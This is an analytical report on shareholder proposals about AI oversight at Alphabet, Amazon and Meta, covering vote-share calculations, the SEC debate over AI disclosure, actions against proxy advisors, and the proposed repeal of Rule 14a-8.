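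One of the seven concerned AI directly. American Baptist Home Mission Societies had asked Amazon's board to identify "instances of misalignment" between its responsible AI standards and its sales of AI and cloud services. Bloomberg's *Amazon Shareholder Resolution Targets AI Work With Israel, DHS* (2025) describes the proposal as focused on contracts with Israel's military and the US Department of Homeland Security. About 30 other shareholders had co-filed it.

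### Support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

These three companies receive most of the AI proposals that go to a vote in the market Glass Lewis tracks. Average support for AI proposals in that market fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Proposals resubmitted in 2026 mostly kept their support, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that investors are losing interest in AI oversight. The table combines Glass Lewis's figures with those for Alphabet's climate proposal from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

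| Repeated proposal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: effect of data centres on climate commitments | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet: use of external data in AI | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Meta: use of external data in AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Alphabet: climate goals and rising energy demand | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Support for these four fell by about 0.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points for all AI proposals. Much of the latest decline may therefore come from a different mix of proposals. One new proposal, which requested a report on water use at Alphabet, won only 1.5%. Amazon may also have lowered the average by keeping AI proposals off its ballot, since this gave more weight to results at Alphabet and Meta, where founders hold a majority of the votes.

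The much larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain, because Glass Lewis lists no repeated proposals for those years. Some of the fall may reflect a real change in investors' views. NBIM, for example, backed a smaller share of sustainability proposals in 2025 than in 2024.

### Removing the founders' votes

At Alphabet and Meta, the official percentages also understate support among outside shareholders. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.9% of the votes, and the proposal on external data received 12.3%. If the founders voted against it, about 26% of the remaining 47.1% supported it. The same calculation also gives 26% for the equivalent proposal at Meta, where the founder controls 60.8% of the votes.

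This calculation gives too low a figure for Alphabet, because the founders' 52.9% is a share of all possible votes, and some shareholders did not vote. Of the 14.2 billion possible votes, about 12.3 billion were cast for or against the proposal. The founders' 7.5 billion were about 61% of those cast. Of the other 4.8 billion, 1.5 billion, or 31%, supported the proposal. Excluding all Class B shares, including those held by other insiders, gives the earlier estimate of about 38%.

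Support for the proposal falls below Glass Lewis's 30% threshold for a board response under the simple calculation, but above it under the two better ones. If the insiders all voted with the board, as seems likely, support among outside shareholders was closer to 38% than to 26%.

The proposal to add AI to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee won 3.7% of the vote. SHARE filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, seeking formal oversight of AI risks to the human rights of users and others, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Founder control does not explain the low support, which was still only about 10% without the founders' votes. Outside investors were far more willing to ask for information about training data than to tell the board which committee should oversee AI.

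Outside shareholders were not simply deferring to Alphabet's board, which they will oppose almost unanimously on an issue they care about. At the same meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote won 31.2% officially, or about 79% without the founders' votes and 96% without Class B shares. No AI proposal has come close to that level of outside support.

### Amazon's AI council

The lowest reported result was 0.001%, for a proposal to create an AI advisory council at Amazon. United for Respect Education Fund, which campaigns for retail and warehouse workers, put it forward after Amazon excluded the responsible AI proposal, which the group had co-filed. The council would have reviewed Amazon's use of AI, robots and automated decisions. Warehouse and other frontline workers would have held most of the seats, alongside independent experts.

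ICCR's *Memorandum in Support of the Floor Proposal* (2026) argues that workers can spot problems that managers miss. It cites a report in which British warehouse workers said they did not know how Amazon set their target rates until they received an automated warning that they had fallen short. Its injury figures are less conclusive. Recorded injury rates rose in 38% of Amazon's warehouses from 2023 to 2024, but not in the other 62%. The memorandum also puts Amazon's overall rate in 2024 at 66% above that of other companies' warehouses, which is a stronger reason for concern but doesn't show that AI was the cause.

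The reported percentage is correct but is almost no guide to investors' opinions. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), which reports the results, records 49,093 votes for the council and 7,888,309,366 against, or 0.0006% in favour. The group had raised the proposal at the meeting itself, under the company's bylaws. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists four shareholder proposals, none of them for the council. Most shareholders vote in advance, on a form that did not include the proposal. The company's representatives can normally vote those shares as they see fit on any item missing from the form.

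The totals fit that explanation. The council and the data-centre climate report each drew 7,888,359,364 votes, counting abstentions. More than 1.4 billion of those votes supported the climate report against the board's advice, yet nearly all of the same votes were cast against the council. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records a similar result for a proposal missing from its proxy statement, which received 8,959 votes for and 12.8 billion against. Most investors never had the chance to vote on the Amazon council proposal, although Glass Lewis treats the result as a sign that investors are reluctant to override boards. If the firm also included the proposal among its ten or more AI proposals, it lowered their average support in 2026 from about 8.4% to 7.6%.

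Shareholders who objected to Amazon leaving proposals off the ballot could still vote against directors. One appeal, PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*, held the nominating and governance committee responsible for the exclusions. Rubinstein faced the most opposition of any director, with 10% of votes against him, followed by the committee's other two members, Jamie Gorelick (7.2%) and Patricia Stonesifer (6.6%). All three were easily re-elected. The campaign may have contributed to the opposition, but all three had also served on the board for more than a decade, and some investors oppose such long tenure in itself.

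## Material risk or ESG overreach: the arguments and the rules

Most investors who file AI proposals argue that poorly supervised AI could cost shareholders money. Critics of ESG (environmental, social and governance) investing suspect that many shareholder campaigns have political rather than financial aims. The Trump administration shares that suspicion. Since late 2025, it has acted against proxy advisors, and the SEC has proposed abolishing the rule that requires companies to put shareholder proposals on their ballots.

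### AI as an ordinary business risk

A company that trains a model on copyrighted books may have to pay their authors. If its chatbot leaks customer records, or its software rejects creditworthy borrowers, it may face lawsuits and lose business. Shareholders bear these losses, so they have the same reason to ask about AI as about debt or factory safety. They ask the board because directors already answer for other major risks, including cybersecurity. Alphabet's directors seem to accept this responsibility. They opposed adding AI to the audit committee's charter by arguing that the full board already oversaw AI.

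A risk is material if it is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor's decisions. According to figures cited by the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee and repeated in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60% of S&P 500 companies view AI as a material risk, but only 15% disclose how their board oversees it. At least 45% therefore see a material risk but don't disclose the board's oversight of it. Some companies already face lawsuits over their AI disclosures, including claims of "AI washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do.

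### The Investor Advisory Committee and the materiality objection

On 4 December 2025 the committee recommended that the SEC issue guidance on AI disclosure. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. Under the recommendation, each company would define what it means by AI and disclose how its board oversees the technology, if it does. It would also report any material effects of AI on its internal operations, such as job cuts, and on its products and customers. The committee wanted to fit these disclosures into existing rules and give companies up to a year to prepare.

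SEC Chairman Paul Atkins stated the materiality objection most clearly at the same meeting. According to the legal blog freewritings.law, he said that existing rules let companies inform investors of anything material about AI, including its effect on their results and the risks it creates. He argued that those rules have lasted because they rely on materiality "rather than on ever-expanding checklists". Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, reports that committee member John Gulliver was concerned that the recommendation would add requirements just as the SEC was trying to streamline them.

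The objection is strongest against the request about board oversight. The committee asked companies to report AI's effects only if those effects were material, but it set no such limit for board oversight, so even a company that barely used AI would have to address the subject. According to freewritings.law, companies probably wouldn't admit that they had no need for an oversight process and would use generic language instead. Commissioner Mark Uyeda thought investors might learn little from the disclosure where responsibility was diffuse or still changing.

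Atkins's approach leaves management to decide what is material, and the committee found that companies do this inconsistently, with some overstating their AI activity and others underreporting it. Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why differences between companies' disclosures were a problem in themselves. They are a problem when they result from exaggeration rather than from how companies use AI. The prediction by the blog freewritings.law that disclosures would be generic is harder to answer, because companies can write boilerplate about material risks too. But even a generic disclosure tells shareholders which directors to question if it names a board committee. The blog suggests reviewing what companies have disclosed under the SEC's cybersecurity rules, which would be a fair test of its prediction. Crowell & Moring thought the SEC unlikely to adopt the recommendation, given its Republican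 majority.

### The board's authority

A shareholder can raise a material risk and still intrude on the board's work. Alphabet's directors made that complaint about the audit committee proposal, which they called prescriptive. The SEC argues more broadly in a fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), that the shareholder proposal rule has become a way to influence dealings between companies and their shareholders that is inconsistent with its original purpose. Directors, unlike someone who files a single proposal, also have to weigh AI against everything else that needs their time and money.

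The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, replies that proposals are almost always non-binding. CII's *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8* adds that investors often vote against them. CII is right about the law but understates the pressure on boards. Glass Lewis expects a board to respond once support reaches about 30%, and directors who ignore a popular proposal may face opposition themselves.

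The votes at Alphabet suggest that investors distinguish between asking a board for information and telling it how to organise itself. The objection therefore has little force against a request for a report, but it does count against proposals that prescribe a structure, such as the 2025 proposal for a board committee on AI that Glass Lewis records at Berkshire Hathaway.

### Voting with other people's money

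In an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*, President Trump accused ISS and Glass Lewis of promoting diversity and ESG agendas "even though investor returns should be the only priority". His examples include their support for racial equity audits and for large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. He argues that the two firms control more than 90% of their market and advise on shares that fund managers hold for millions of Americans. Because clients often follow the advice, the firms can influence the largest US companies through savers' shares.

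Part of Trump's argument is hard to dispute, since a nurse whose pension fund owns Microsoft shares did not choose the proxy advisor and would struggle to find out how it influenced a vote. But he gives no example involving AI, and the advisors' record on AI provides little support for his argument. Glass Lewis generally opposes directors over AI only after material harm to shareholders, which is close to the financial test he demands. ISS has no AI rule for director elections, and both firms recommended voting against Zevin's proposal on customer data at Alphabet.

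The charge fits some activists better, since they are open about their politics. But a proponent's motives do not determine whether a risk is real, and other shareholders can judge the request for themselves.

### A conservative group's AI proposal

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) has politics opposite to those critics usually associate with ESG, which makes it a useful test. In 2024 it complained of "woke bias" in Google's Gemini and said Alphabet's board had failed to keep the company politically neutral. Yet its proposal on external data won more support from minority shareholders than any other AI proposal at Alphabet and Meta in 2026.

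Much of NLPC's argument resembles those made by digital rights campaigners. Before Alphabet's 2025 meeting, NLPC objected that the company trained Gemini on data from people who used Google Search and YouTube without realising they were supplying it. It also said that a revised privacy policy let Alphabet use personal photos, videos and text without explicit consent. The investor network PRI classifies the 2026 version of the proposal, listed as *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, as "Social" and "Digital rights".

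The proposal does well against the first two charges. Copyright and privacy claims can be expensive, so the risk is plausibly material, and a report would leave the board free to decide what to do. The proposal does less well by Trump's standard because NLPC asked Alphabet to assess risks to "public welfare" as well as to its operations and finances, which goes beyond investor returns.

Votes do not show investors' reasons, and many who backed the request may dislike NLPC's politics. But the result would be surprising if investors divided over AI as they do over ESG. The proponents are also mixed, as in 2025, when NLPC, the Christian fund manager Inspire Investing and the Canadian group SHARE all asked Alphabet to study AI risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025).

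Some AI proposals are closer to the familiar ESG dispute. Those about data centres and climate targets concern emissions, which is one of Trump's examples. A 2026 proposal at Walmart dealt with the effects of AI and automation on workers. But a request that the Southern Company, a US electricity supplier, report on data-centre costs is easy to defend as a financial question. The ESG label alone is a poor guide to whether any of these proposals deserves support.

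### How investors use proxy advice

The case against the advisors also depends on how closely investors follow them. An investor with few staff may adopt an advisor's benchmark policy and follow most of its recommendations. An investor with firmer views can write a custom policy for an advisor to apply, or do its own research and treat the advisor's report as one source among several. Large investors routinely tailor or override recommendations, according to Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*. On AI, the benchmark policy probably has the most influence on investors with no policy of their own.

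JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped relying on proxy advisors for its US votes in early 2026. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, Banking Dive reported. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had called the advisors "incompetent", according to *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026).

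The change removes outside advisors from JPMorgan's US votes, but JPMorgan still votes shares bought with its clients' money. If it makes a poor or political judgment on an AI proposal, savers are no better able to object than before.

### Glass Lewis's four perspectives

Glass Lewis also plans to replace its single benchmark policy in September 2027 with four perspectives: management-aligned, governance fundamentals, active owner and sustainability. The table shows how each might treat two kinds of AI proposal, inferred from the perspectives' names. Glass Lewis may define them differently.

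| Perspective | Report on AI training data | Duty to oversee AI for a named committee |
|---|---|---|
| Management-aligned | Against if the board opposes it | Against if the board opposes it |
| Governance fundamentals | For if shareholders cannot judge the board's oversight without it | For if no directors are clearly responsible |
| Active owner | For if the risk could reduce long-term value | For if dialogue has failed and the change would help |
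| Sustainability | For if the data use could harm the company or the public | For if it would better protect users or workers |

Offering four perspectives would make it harder for critics to accuse Glass Lewis of imposing its own politics, because each client would have to choose. But that choice could become controversial. A public pension fund in a state whose officials oppose ESG might struggle to defend choosing the sustainability perspective, even if it wanted that perspective only for AI.

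### Action against the proxy advisors

Trump's executive order directs the SEC to enforce anti-fraud law against misleading proxy advice and to assess whether proxy advisors must register as investment advisers. It also directs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, to investigate the advisors, and the Labor Department to revise its rules on how private pension plans vote. The order does not ban any kind of recommendation.

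Another instruction requires the SEC to analyse whether fund managers that coordinate their votes through a proxy advisor form a "group" under the rules on large shareholdings. Members of a group count their shares together, so several managers with less than 5% each could cross the reporting threshold. If the SEC finds that such managers form a group, those that already speak cautiously to avoid the longer Schedule 13D form would have another reason not to press AI companies jointly.

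On 5 August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a letter it had sent ISS in 1987. In the letter, the department said it did not then intend to challenge ISS under antitrust law, on the understanding that ISS would advise on voting and governance but stay out of companies' operations. The department now says that ISS's corporate consulting conflicts with that understanding and that the market's concentration raises competition concerns. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the department has not accused ISS of breaking the law. The department also said that proxy advice is "not inherently problematic".

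The department's statement may apply to investor advocacy on AI, although it does not mention AI. The department says antitrust law leaves room for most advocacy on corporate governance, but does not protect investors who use shares in competing companies to encourage a market-wide cut in output. Asking Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft how their boards oversee AI looks safe by that standard. Investors who pressed all three to slow the release of new models would be taking a larger legal risk.

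Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have sued ISS, alleging that it put sustainability ahead of investors' returns. Morrison Foerster reports that no court had ruled on those allegations by August 2026, and that federal judges had blocked some state laws requiring financial justifications for sustainability advice. ISS is also fighting an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on its clients' votes. ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026) announces a court brief opposing the subpoena.

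### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

The SEC's proposal of 16 September 2026 would affect AI campaigns more directly, because almost all US proposals on AI reach the ballot under Rule 14a-8. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, Atkins (2026) argues that Congress never gave the SEC authority to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. He says that question belongs to the company's state of incorporation and, if the state permits, to the company's governing documents. He denies trying to silence shareholders and expects states to develop sensible rules as they compete to attract companies.

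According to *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026), others expect that competition to produce a "race to bottom". Managers usually have much say in where a company incorporates, so a state could attract them by making proposals hard to file. Atkins's critics can also point out that the SEC has applied the rule since 1942, though long use doesn't prove that the SEC has the authority to do so. Atkins argues that even an entrenched rule needs review.

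The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save about $49,000 per proposal, or about $39.6 million a year. Alphabet alone earned that annual total in under three hours in 2025. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the change, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. But if Atkins is right that the law does not authorise the rule, the SEC could not keep it, whatever its costs and benefits.

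McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe to show what the SEC left out. They found that share prices rose about 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. This is a reason to value the rule in general, but it has little bearing on AI proposals, which are mostly requests for reports and have all failed at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026.

CII's main argument for the rule is that it gives companies and investors one predictable national system. It calls shareholder proposals a "pressure-release valve" for diversified investors, who cannot simply sell a company's shares when they disagree with its board. Without them, CII expects disputes to move to courts, or to more costly and disruptive campaigns against directors.

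The investor coalition ICCR sent the SEC a comment letter within a week of the SEC announcing its proposal. McRitchie, who draws on evidence from ICCR, CII and others, describes shareholder proposals as a cheap early warning of risks. He adds that, under the SEC's proposal, state law and company bylaws would decide whether investors could file at all, and that many boards can rewrite their bylaws without asking shareholders. ICCR's members could also lose bargaining power, since the AI agreements with CVS Health and Equifax followed shareholder proposals they had filed. NLPC could lose bargaining power too, because both it and Zevin would lose their federal route to Alphabet's ballot.

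A shareholder could still raise a proposal under state law and pay to campaign for it, but a companion change to Rule 14a-4 would make the campaign harder to win. At present, a company generally cannot use the proxies it holds to vote against a proposal left off its own proxy form if the proponent has solicited enough other shareholders. The amendment would let the company vote a shareholder's proxy this way unless that shareholder ticked a box to refuse. Atkins presents the box as a new right for shareholders, who currently cannot opt out when a company has this power. But most people leave defaults unchanged, and the vote on Amazon's AI council suggests how lopsided the results could be. The SEC considered reversing the default as an alternative.

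Comments closed on 20 November. The SEC had not taken a final vote by 1 December, but it could still do so before the 2027 annual meeting season. Opponents want Congress to intervene, and legal experts told Webb and Gambetta that a lawsuit could put the change on hold.
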